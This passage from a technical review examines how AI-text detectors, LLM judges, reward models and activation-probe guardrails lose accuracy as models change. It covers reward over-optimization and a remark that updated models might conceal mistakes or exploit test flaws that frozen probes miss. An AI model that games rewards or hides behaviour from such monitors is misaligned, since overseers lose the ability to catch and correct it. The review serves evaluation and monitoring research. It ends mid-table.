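The 3.8% detection rate for Muse-Glimmer is worse than a well-prepared journal would face, because that detector was trained only on text from Meta's models. A detector trained on all 22 earlier versions from the three vendors caught 42.5%. For GPT-5, the wider training data made almost no difference. A detector trained on the 11 versions that preceded it caught 26.7%, against 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's, presumably because no vendor in the study had yet released a model that wrote like GPT-5.

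### Vocabulary distance as a warning sign

Models favor different words. Two raters compared a sample of rewritten abstracts with the originals and found that Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the human authors in 28 of 40 abstracts, while GPT-5 did so in 7 of 40. A detector that has learned to treat infrequent use of "we" as a sign of AI would therefore catch Llama 4 Maverick more easily than GPT-5.

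To measure such differences, Nakajima and Mizuno pooled each version's rewrites and calculated what share of the total each word made up. They then compared every pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the two sets of rewrites, and M(w) is their average. The JSD is 0 when the word shares are identical and 1 when the texts have no words in common. If one model's rewrites were 80% "show" and 20% "reveal", and another's were 20% "show" and 80% "reveal", the JSD would be about 0.28.

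Across the 253 pairs of versions, the catch rate, averaged over both directions of transfer, tended to be lower when the JSD was larger. The rank correlation was −0.85, and −0.80 after adjustment for release dates, vendors and text lengths. Detectors one release behind failed only on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of the nearest earlier version by the same vendor.

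The JSD is practical as a warning sign because it takes only a sample of rewrites, which anyone with access to a new model can produce on the day it comes out. Running the detector on that sample is a more direct test, since the operators know every text in it is AI-written and can count how many the detector catches. The JSD is more useful for deciding which old versions can be left out of a new training set. It is also calculated without human writing, so it cannot distinguish a model that has moved towards human vocabulary from one that has moved away. The study gives no JSD cut-off above which a detector becomes unsafe.

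### Screening for all 23 versions at once

A journal with rewrites from all 23 versions could train a specialized detector for each version and flag an abstract if any detector flags it, an approach Nakajima and Mizuno call the union. Or it could train one pooled detector on all the rewrites. The researchers also tested the union with a stricter threshold, chosen so that the detectors together would flag about 1% of human-written abstracts.

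| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median catch rate | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, each detector set to 1% | 11.9% | Almost 100% | 1.4% |
| Union, whole screen set to 1% | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| Pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The first screen wrongly flags about one human author in eight. The detectors' false alarms overlap only partly, so the total rises with every version the journal adds. The pooled detector avoids this but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, even though its training data include such rewrites. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone misses 2.6%.

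### Why the pooled detector misses a third of Muse-Glimmer rewrites

The simplest explanation is that the pooled detector saw too few Muse-Glimmer rewrites. To keep the comparison fair, Nakajima and Mizuno trained every detector on one rewrite per paper, so the pooled detector saw only about 138 Muse-Glimmer rewrites (3,164 divided by 23), while the dedicated one saw 3,164. The number of examples matters for this model. In a smaller experiment with 396 training papers, a dedicated detector caught 84.6% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, compared with 97.4% when trained on 3,164.

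In a supplementary experiment, the researchers removed the limit and trained the pooled detector on every available rewrite, so that it had as many from Muse-Glimmer as the dedicated detector had. It still missed 37.9% on average, with a median of 31.2% and a range from 10.7% to 74.7% across the 10 splits. The researchers kept the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, although each pass was now 23 times as long. Of the 230 detectors they trained this way, across all pool sizes, 22 had a median catch rate below 50% on versions in their own training data. None of the pooled detectors trained on the smaller budget had a rate that low. Training had become unstable, so the experiment does not show what well-tuned training on all the rewrites would achieve.

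Limited capacity, meaning a network too small to learn 23 styles together, is harder to assess. On the best split, the same kind of network missed 10.7% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites. If it did as well as usual on the other versions, limited capacity cannot explain most of the 33.8%. The next step in the joint-fit test is to train a larger classifier, but the study trained its pooled detectors on only one network size.

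The results show little sign of conflicting relations, in which a clue would point to AI in one model's text and to a human in another's. Detectors trained only on GPT-4 catch almost no text by GPT-5.6, and those trained only on GPT-5.6 catch almost none by GPT-4, but the pooled detector catches over 93% of each model's rewrites. One classifier can evidently use the clues for both models, and the specialized detectors had not learned the clues for the other model.

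A detector trained on one model and a detector trained on pooled models can also disagree, more mildly, about how strong the evidence is. Suppose Muse-Glimmer is ten times as likely as a human author to write a certain abstract, and no other model would write it. For a detector trained on equal numbers of human and Muse-Glimmer texts, the correct odds that the abstract is AI-written are 10 to 1. In the pooled data, only one AI text in 23 comes from Muse-Glimmer, so the correct odds fall to 10 to 23 and the abstract is probably human. More data or a bigger network would not change this. A pooled detector that is allowed few false alarms will do best overall if it leaves unflagged the AI texts that most resemble human ones.

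Muse-Glimmer's rewrites may well be of that kind. Even its dedicated detector has the lowest catch rate of the 23. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 stay closest to the original abstracts, and the pooled detector misses these two versions most often (Qwen2.5 at 8.8%). This evidence is weak because it comes from only two versions and because a rewrite can keep the meaning of an abstract while changing its style.

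The union provides better evidence because it consists of dedicated detectors, so it is not short of Muse-Glimmer examples or capacity. Its misses on Muse-Glimmer still rise from 1.4% to 16.4% when all 23 detectors have to share a false-positive rate of about 1%. Covering many models at a low false-positive rate can therefore, by itself, produce about half as many misses as the pooled detector has, though a better way of combining the 23 scores might produce fewer. The pooled detector's remaining misses probably come from the small number of examples and, in the larger run, from unstable training.

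### A commercial detector

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used a commercial detector, Pangram, to screen submissions to its position-paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 400 rewrites by each model version and 5,000 human abstracts, of which it flagged one. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written, a standard that favors the detector. The share of rewrites missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

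GPT-5 was the easiest version for Pangram to detect and one of the two hardest for detectors trained on earlier models, so difficulty depends on the detector as well as the model. Timing is a likely reason, since the audited version of Pangram came out in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and about three months before Muse-Glimmer. Pangram's very low false-positive rate, about 0.02%, must also make it miss some AI-written text, so its misses are not directly comparable with those of detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate.

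Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the same product, Pangram, after an earlier model release. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram labeled only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. The company reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4 texts at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts, subject matter or text length may explain the gap. Pangram's performance on GPT-5.4 improved greatly with the May update.

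The audit also found that Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences, with the same models and prompts in both. If a journal began to receive more medical papers, its detector would therefore miss a larger share of rewrites, even if authors kept using the same model.

### Other experiments across generators

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) found a break in transfer between models at almost the same place. Seven OpenAI models each wrote 400 essays on two public questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors used about a dozen measures of how predictable an essay and its sentences are to GPT-2, a small older language model. Detectors trained on essays from any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini had AUROCs above 0.8 on essays from the other four. Detectors also transferred well between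 GPT-5 and o4-mini, but poorly between those two and the other five.

These detectors never counted particular words, so a change in the words it uses most often cannot fully explain why GPT-5 was different. Reasoning before answering cannot fully explain it either, because o1 and o3-mini also do this and behaved like GPT-4.

Hao also trained a detector on essays from all seven models together, and it worked very well on each of them. This result looks better than that of the pooled detector for abstracts, but the task was easier because the detector had the full set of training essays from every model and there were only two essay questions. Hao also measured AUROC rather than the catch rate at a low false-positive rate.

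The losses on GenDrift-30K, the dataset by Kristanto and colleagues, look mild in comparison. They trained a RoBERTa detector on text by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and report 90.1% accuracy on GPT-3.5, 87.5% on GPT-4 and 86.8% on Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy fell much further, to 73.1%, on AI text paraphrased by another program. An ensemble that added a predictability score and a few measures of style was more accurate on all four kinds of text, with 87.3% on the paraphrased text.

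This is weaker evidence about new generators, because other things changed too. The human training texts were news, encyclopedia entries and scientific abstracts, while the human test texts were paragraphs from scientific articles. The published description of the test data also lists no GPT-3.5 text, so it is unclear where the figure for the familiar generator comes from. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 8.9% of the human scientific texts, and with a threshold that loose, a detector can keep catching AI text that it would miss if only 1% of human texts were wrongly flagged.

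Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) report the most reassuring results in *LLMTrace*, a collection of English and Russian texts by 38 language models. They removed all texts by one developer's models from the training data, then tested the detector on one of those models. They did this for Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of AI-written texts it detected never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points.

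This is consistent with the collapse at Muse-Glimmer. Leaving out a developer tests detectors on an unfamiliar vendor, but the remaining training data still contain many models from the same period. The DeepSeek model in the test was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and other Qwen models stayed in the training data. Detectors in the PNAS experiment also transferred well between vendors within a generation. They failed on a model that wrote unlike any earlier model, and removing one developer from a collection of contemporaries does not simulate that.

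*LLMTrace* also shows how trends across release dates can mislead. One of its detectors marks which passages of a mixed text an AI wrote, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.11 for each year by which a generator was newer. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute this trend to the oldest generators in the test also being small open models with few examples in the training data. The detector scored between 0.29 and 0.50 on such models and between 0.83 and 0.90 on leading commercial ones.

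The same problem can produce the opposite trend if a company has had years to collect text from old models but only days to collect it from new ones. Pangram's misses showed no significant correlation with release date. Because its training data are not public, those misses cannot be used to determine whether newer models are inherently harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno avoid the problem in their own detectors by giving each the same number of rewrites.

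### Changes in human writing

All these experiments treat human writing as fixed, but it changes too, and a detector may then start to misclassify it as AI-generated. This is hard to measure because nobody can be sure which recent texts people wrote unaided. Ren and colleagues therefore used older texts. They imagined that language models had spread in 2010, trained detectors on human abstracts from that year, and tested them on abstracts from the preprint server arXiv up to 2020, when human authorship was still practically certain.

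Their supervised detector, which judged single sentences, misclassified 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written and 26.6% of those from 2020, although nobody had changed the detector or used AI to write the sentences. They also tested a popular method by Liang and colleagues that estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection without classifying each sentence. It estimated a share of 2.3% for purely human text from 2010 and 15.1% for purely human text from 2020.

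Some of this drift may come from new subjects rather than new habits of style, since the samples represent whatever researchers posted to arXiv each year. Either way, text that used to be rare among human authors has become common, so a change in human writing has altered the relation between text and authorship. A threshold set on old human text no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. The 1% rate in the PNAS study, for instance, holds for abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and the rate for abstracts that people write today could be higher.

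Detectors now face a gap of less than ten years, because developers can train them on human text from as late as 2022. Ren and colleagues trained supervised detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Even over this shorter gap, the detectors estimated more than three times as much growth in AI use as a method that adapts to new text did. The true growth is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one.

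The adaptive method, called test-time adaptation, retrains the detector on the unlabeled texts that people are currently submitting. It needs reliable examples of one class only. If human writing is stable and the generator is new, the known class is human text, and training looks for the classifier f that solves

minimize P_new(f(X) = human), while P_human(f(X) = human) = 1

The detector must classify all known human texts as human while accepting as few of the new texts as possible. If 60% of the new texts are human, it has to accept at least that 60%, and it reaches this minimum only by rejecting all the AI texts. It can do this without labeled examples from the new generator. In practice, the algorithm alternates between estimating the share of each class and retraining the classifier.

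With five recent language models, this method worked about as well as supervised training on text from the model being detected. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

When human writing changes, a detector can instead treat AI text as the known class, because anyone can generate fresh examples. In the historical experiment, the share of human sentences that the adapted detector recognized went from 90.2% in 2010 to 89.8% in 2020. For a variant that also used labeled human text from 2010, the share fell from 91.1% to 85.9%. The old labels may have hurt accuracy, as one would expect under concept drift, but the two versions also used different amounts of data. The version without those labels was worse at catching AI text, however, and Ren and colleagues suspect that good detectors will still need some verified human writing.

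Test-time adaptation relies on the assumption that the known class has not changed and that some classifier can separate it from the other class. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when human and AI writing change together. Journals today probably face this situation, because authors read a lot of AI-written text and may pick up its habits.

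## Experiments with judges and reward models that score newer models' answers

Detectors of AI-written text can hardly avoid concept drift, because a new generator changes the relation between text and authorship. Judges of mathematical answers are less exposed to it, because an answer key determines which answers are correct, whoever wrote them. But judges trained on older models' answers do worse on those of newer models, and a reward model can become less accurate as the policy it trains changes.

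### What an answer key holds constant

An answer key gives the correct final result for each question, so the grading standard stays the same when the generator changes. P(Y|X) is therefore unchanged, as long as X is the question together with the full answer. When a judge's accuracy drops, the new answers may be of a kind that was rare in the judge's training data, or they may be harder for any judge to grade. The judge may also have relied on a feature that no longer correlates with correctness.

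In an invented example of such a feature, a judge prefers answers that end with a check of the result. When only one of two answers by an older generator includes a check, that answer is correct 80% of the time. A newer generator adds checks to many of its wrong answers too, and the figure falls to 55%. As with the refusal phrase, this is concept drift in the feature the judge uses, although the grade for any given full answer under the answer key has not changed.

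### The shelf-life experiment

Singh and colleagues simulated the arrival of new models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by dividing nine open models into a weak group and a strong group. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style math problems, the weak models solved between 17% and 26% of problems per attempt, and the strong ones between 42% and 50%. The strong models were mostly newer. For example, Gemma 2 was in the weak group and Gemma 3 in the strong one.

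Each generator answered every question 20 times. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one by the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by recognizing the better model's style. Because every pair contains exactly one correct answer, the strong models' higher pass rates do not cause label shift. The weak and strong sets also cover the same questions.

The researchers trained judges from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, using example verdicts with explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate the correct verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favor a correct verdict over an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two.

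A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%. Write A(weak, strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak generators' answers and tested on strong generators' answers. The three main measures are then:

- future-proofing = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)
- refresh advantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)
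- backward compatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)

For example, the Mistral judge trained with the combined recipe on weak answers got 71.4% of weak pairs and 65.2% of strong pairs right, a future-proofing score of −6.2 points. Training on strong answers instead raised accuracy on strong pairs to 71.1%, a refresh advantage of 5.9 points, but lowered accuracy on weak pairs to 68.5%, a backward compatibility score of −2.9 points.

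| Base model | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
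| | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |
| Average | | −3.6 | +4.1 | −1.1 |

These values are calculated from the study's table of scores on questions that the judges had not seen in training. The study's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral with DPO, but the table lists it under Ministral with the combined recipe. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, a single score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. All nine judges did worse on strong answers, but they were tested on many of the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from nine separate experiments would be.

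The changes were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Averaged over two base models, they were −0.9 points for future-proofing, +2.7 for refresh advantage and +0.7 for backward compatibility. Singh and colleagues suggest that judges have more difficulty with new generators when assessing long reasoning than when assessing factual knowledge.

Switching to new questions could lower a judge's score more than switching to new generators. The Mistral judge trained with DPO on weak answers scored 76.6% on fresh weak answers to questions from its training set and 68.6% on weak answers to unseen questions. This 8-point drop is more than twice the same judge's drop when it moved to strong answers.

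The researchers also tried continual training, in which they trained the weak-answer judges further on strong answers instead of training new judges from scratch. They report that this removed most of the advantage of training from scratch for two of the three base models. But in their table of scores, continual training improved accuracy on strong answers to unseen questions by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral, while training from scratch on strong answers had gained 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3. The future-proofing score, which is a difference between two accuracies, did move closer to zero, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mainly because the judges got worse on weak answers.

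### Harder answers or unfamiliar ones

Strong models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, such as one wrong sign in a page of otherwise sound algebra, where a weak model might misread the question. Using the same questions for both groups does not remove this confound, because the answers themselves differ in how hard they are to judge.

The base models, which had no special training on weak answers, also did worse on strong ones, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral. Their average loss of 3.5 points is almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6, which suggests that difficulty could explain nearly all of the trained judges' loss.

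Eight of the nine strong-trained judges did better on strong answers than on weak ones, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain why weak-trained judges did worse on strong answers. If strong answers lower any judge's performance by d points, and answers from the group a judge was not trained on lower it by m points, then a weak-trained judge loses d + m when it moves to strong answers. That loss averaged 3.6 points. A strong-trained judge that moves to weak answers loses m − d, which averaged 1.6 points. Solving for both gives m = 2.6 and d = 1.0, so most of the weak-trained judges' loss would come from unfamiliarity.

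That calculation assumes that unfamiliar answers lower accuracy by the same amount in both directions and that strong answers aren't better training material. If strong answers are better training material, d could be larger. The published averages are therefore compatible with a difficulty effect of 1 point or of 3.5. A better test would match weak and strong pairs on how often a set of independent judges gets them wrong, and compare the two kinds of training within each level of difficulty.

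The refresh advantage avoids part of this problem because it compares two judges on the same answers. The average gain of 4.1 points shows that training can improve how these judges grade strong answers. It doesn't show whether the weak-trained judges lacked examples or had learned a cue that no longer worked.

On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers scored only 1.1 points lower than judges trained on weak answers, so what they learned mostly works for both groups. If a cue indicated correct answers in one group and wrong answers in the other, a judge that had learned it from strong answers should do badly on weak ones. This backward compatibility therefore fits gaps in the old training data better than widespread conflict between the two groups in how cues relate to correctness. Training a judge on equal numbers of weak and strong answers, as in the joint-fit test, would test this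 more directly, but the study did not include such a judge.

### Reward models during training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to preferences between a starting policy's answers and then train the policy to get high scores from the reward model. They usually penalize the policy for moving away from the starting policy, because the reward model was fitted only to preferences between that policy's answers.

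A reward model's score can keep rising while people like the answers less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton called this over-optimization in 2022 and studied it with a large "gold" reward model whose scores stand in for human preferences. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller reward model, then scores the policy trained against the smaller model.

### Reweighting the old preferences

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes over-optimization to covariate shift combined with a misspecified reward model. Even with unlimited preference data on the starting policy's answers, training would produce the reward model that best fits those answers, not the current policy's.

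For a prompt s, a preferred answer a₁ and a rejected answer a₀, the importance weight for the comparison is

w = [π_new(a₁|s) π_new(a₀|s)] / [π_old(a₁|s) π_old(a₀|s)]

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the starting and current policies give to an answer. The full ratio also contains the probability that a person prefers a₁ to a₀, once above the line and once below. It cancels only if preferences between the same two answers have not changed, so the formula has the covariate-shift assumption built in.

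Most monitors need a domain classifier to estimate importance weights, but here developers can calculate them exactly, because a language model computes the probability of every token. A language model also gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so in theory the two policies always overlap, but the weights can be very large. For a pair of 50-token summaries, if each of the 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

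The paper's error bound shows what this costs. With N comparisons, a largest weight W and a largest possible loss C, the bound on how far the reweighted model falls short of the best one includes the term

W C √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

which holds with probability 1 − δ. For the 278,496 pairs in the experiments and 95% confidence, this is about 0.005 × W × C. Once the largest weight reaches about 200, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing.

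The researchers therefore flattened the weights in their language experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 14,000 into about 1.01. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the old preferences with the new weights. They also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

On a Reddit summarization task, a gold model compared the trained policy's summaries with reference summaries. For Pythia 1B, a small open language model, the win rate averaged over three runs was 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. Single runs with three other policies also improved, by 9 to 28 points. On a chatbot task, the gains from three rounds were only about 3 points.

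A further set of runs with Pythia 1B separated the parts of the method:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with a reset of the optimizer and value estimates | 60.0% |
| Original reward model, penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model and new penalty, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model and new penalty, three rounds | 71.7% |

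Changing the penalty alone gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-round method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are too few to credit to reweighting, since each row is a single run and the standard method's win rate for this model varied by several points between experiments. Stronger weights did not help consistently. In another set of runs, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%.

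A small artificial experiment gives clearer support for the theory. The "answers" were points in a square, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface. The researchers used the full weights without flattening. Retraining made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, which came close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

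The method's success is therefore weak evidence that covariate shift causes over-optimization in practice. In the main experiments, a single fixed gold model labeled all the preferences, always favoring the answer it scored higher, so P(Y|X) could not change for complete answers. In a long project with human raters, P(Y|X) may also change because the raters or their instructions change. The weights in the language experiments were nearly equal, so those experiments hardly tested whether reweighting corrects the reward model.

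### Reward models that use unlabeled new answers

Reweighting reuses old answers, so it cannot add kinds of answers that the old data lacks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which also trains on unlabeled answers from the new distribution. One part of the network learns to tell old answers from new ones using the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to make those representations harder to separate while also learning from the old preferences. If the representations of good old answers end up close to those of good new ones, the reward model can score the new answers correctly without new labels.

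Their theorem bounds the error on new answers:

new error ≤ old error + (K/2) W₁

Here K limits how quickly the reward can change between nearby answers, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old answers would have to move to match the distribution of the new ones. The bound can hold only if the true preferences don't reverse between old answers and nearby new ones, which can't be verified from unlabeled answers.

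Wu and Choudhury describe how aligning a model's representations of old and new tasks can go wrong. Suppose a model learns to find the one vegetable in a list of fruits, and the new task is to find the one fruit in a list of vegetables. The intended rule is "pick the odd one out", but "pick the item that isn't a fruit" works just as well on the old task. The model can align the two sets of representations and still keep the wrong rule. Cai and colleagues found a related danger with satellite images, where training features to make old and new images look alike turned an apparent covariate shift into an apparent change in the relation between inputs and labels.

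Most of the tests changed the language or quality of the text, not the generator. The method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring them from polished text to ordinary internet posts. It did less well when transferring from short fragments of arguments to full student essays, where it raised rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on labeled essays.

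Wu and Choudhury tested a changing policy in one experiment, using prompts from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones that sound harmful. After each pass of training, they sampled answers from the current policy and used them, unlabeled, to adapt the reward model. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Like the gold-model experiments, this test gives little evidence about what happens when people's preferences change, because the correct behavior for each prompt stayed fixed. Neither study compared its method with the other's.

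### Calibration while the policy changes

The results so far concern which answer a judge prefers, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) checked whether a frozen judge's scores still worked as probabilities while the policy learned from them. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model learning to solve math problems. The judge, built by the researchers' company, FuturixAI, was a model with about 27 billion parameters and an added, trained output layer. It estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the answer key.

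The researchers calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled answers by four other models and then left it unchanged. The policy produced 25,600 answers during training, and the researchers graded these with the answer key, either alongside the judge's scoring or afterwards. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the answers into ten groups by score, calculated the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps.

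The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.048 on the math answers used to calibrate it and 0.074 on the policy's answers. For a second judge, which took its probabilities from the same base model's next-word predictions, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.141. The first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, without the growing gap that over-optimization would produce. Each judge graded the policy it had trained, so the two judges did not grade exactly the same answers.

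This was a fairly easy test because the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose only from 72.2% to 76.8% over 100 training steps, and the judge was about 15 times the policy's size. In the shelf-life study, some answers came from generators larger than the judges, which is closer to using an old judge on a stronger new model. Agnihotri and Kapoor also did only one run for each reward and used only math problems.

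Their results on harder problems show that difficulty can affect a judge even when the generator stays the same. They repeated the training on 1,758 problems that the original policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's AUROC was 0.89, down from 0.956 on the full set, and its average score was 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct.

Label shift could explain some of the excess confidence. In the math answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. If only the share of correct answers had changed, a score of 0.50 on the hard problems should be adjusted to about 0.27. But label shift alone would leave AUROC unchanged, so the answers must also have changed in a way that affects how the judge ranks them, perhaps because correct and incorrect answers became harder to tell apart. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labeled hard answers.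 This could correct the average score, but their standard method, which fits a rising curve to the scores, would not change the ranking.

The policy learned mainly from that ranking. Its training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so adding the same amount to all eight scores has no effect. Across the full training set, in groups with only one correct answer, the calibrated judge ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge and 12.5% for random choice. But the two trained policies reached 76.8% and 75.5% on held-out problems, a difference that could be chance. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so a better ranking could not help there.

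## Experiments with activation probes after a model update

When a judge starts grading a new model, the answers change, so it is hard to tell whether they are unfamiliar or just harder to grade. Probes that classify prompts allow a stricter experiment. Researchers run the same labeled prompts through a model before and after an update and apply the same frozen probe to both sets of activations. Any loss of accuracy must then come from changes in how the network represents the prompts.

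### What identical prompts rule out and leave out

If the rubric stays fixed, a model update can change only the relationship between activations and labels. Each prompt also has scores from both before and after the update, so researchers don't need importance weights or a region of overlap.

The design's weakness is that all the prompts and labels come from before the update. A new model might conceal its mistakes or exploit a flaw in a test in ways the old one never did, and the old prompts contain no examples of this. Probes for such behavior need labels for what each model does, and those labels can themselves be questionable. A good result shows that a probe still detects what it was trained to detect, but it is little evidence that the probe would recognize a new kind of behavior.

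### Which updates damage a probe's ranking

Duan trained probes on two small instruction-following models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them after 12 routine kinds of update. The probes covered four tasks at six layers of each network, with five probes per layer trained on different subsets of the data. Three of the updates had no public version for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells, of model, update, task, layer and training subset.

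Some of the updates only compress the model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The other updates train the model further. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Operators can keep the correction separate or merge it into W. QLoRA learns the same kind of correction on top of a quantized model.

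| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between compression and training doesn't depend on the cutoff of 0.05. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells show a big drop, compared with more than 35% in every LoRA group. Duan suggests that quantization leaves probes intact because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and this also keeps the internal states nearly the same. Fine-tuning isn't designed to preserve outputs. Merging the correction made almost no difference, so the probes fail because the weights changed, not because of how operators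 serve the model.

The percentages are less certain than one might expect from the number of cells, because the 720 cells in each LoRA row come from only six trained corrections, three per model, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. All the QLoRA cells come from safety training, while the LoRA rows average over general, safety and privacy training, so the higher QLoRA rate may be due to what the model learned rather than to quantization.

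How much AUROC fell depended as much on the probe's task as on the update. Across all updates, it fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes prompts and 8% for a task called refusal-compliance. The personal-information probes also started with the lowest AUROC, with a median of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for refusal-compliance. Duan points out that two of the seven training updates directly changed how the model handles personal information, and that a feature as narrow as the presence of an address may be easy to displace.

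Safety training, however, did little harm to the refusal-compliance probes, so retraining a behavior doesn't always break the related probe. But the result is only weak evidence about monitoring refusals, because the labels in that task record whether a prompt is unsafe or only sounds unsafe, not whether the updated model refuses it. In a small check of 12 cells, probes on activations from the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

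Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to see whether the updates had destroyed the information or only moved it. In the median cell, the new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if the old probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, the new one would reach about 0.898.

Duan also tried to predict how much an update would damage a probe before testing the probe on the updated model. For a family of updates absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model absent from the training data, the gain was smaller, at 0.67 compared with 0.64, although this case matters most when a company replaces its model. The study included only two models, which limited what this part of it could find.

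### When the threshold fails and the ranking doesn't

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but an operator runs a probe at one threshold, so Shire and Kim (2026) froze the threshold along with the probe in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and moved both to another public version of the same model. They tested 16 pairs of versions, with up to 9 billion parameters, and ran two of the pairs on a second dataset, for 18 main cases. In each case, they split the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

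In the first phase, all nine cases started from a base model, trained only to continue text. In the second phase, eight of the nine cases started from a model that already followed instructions. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
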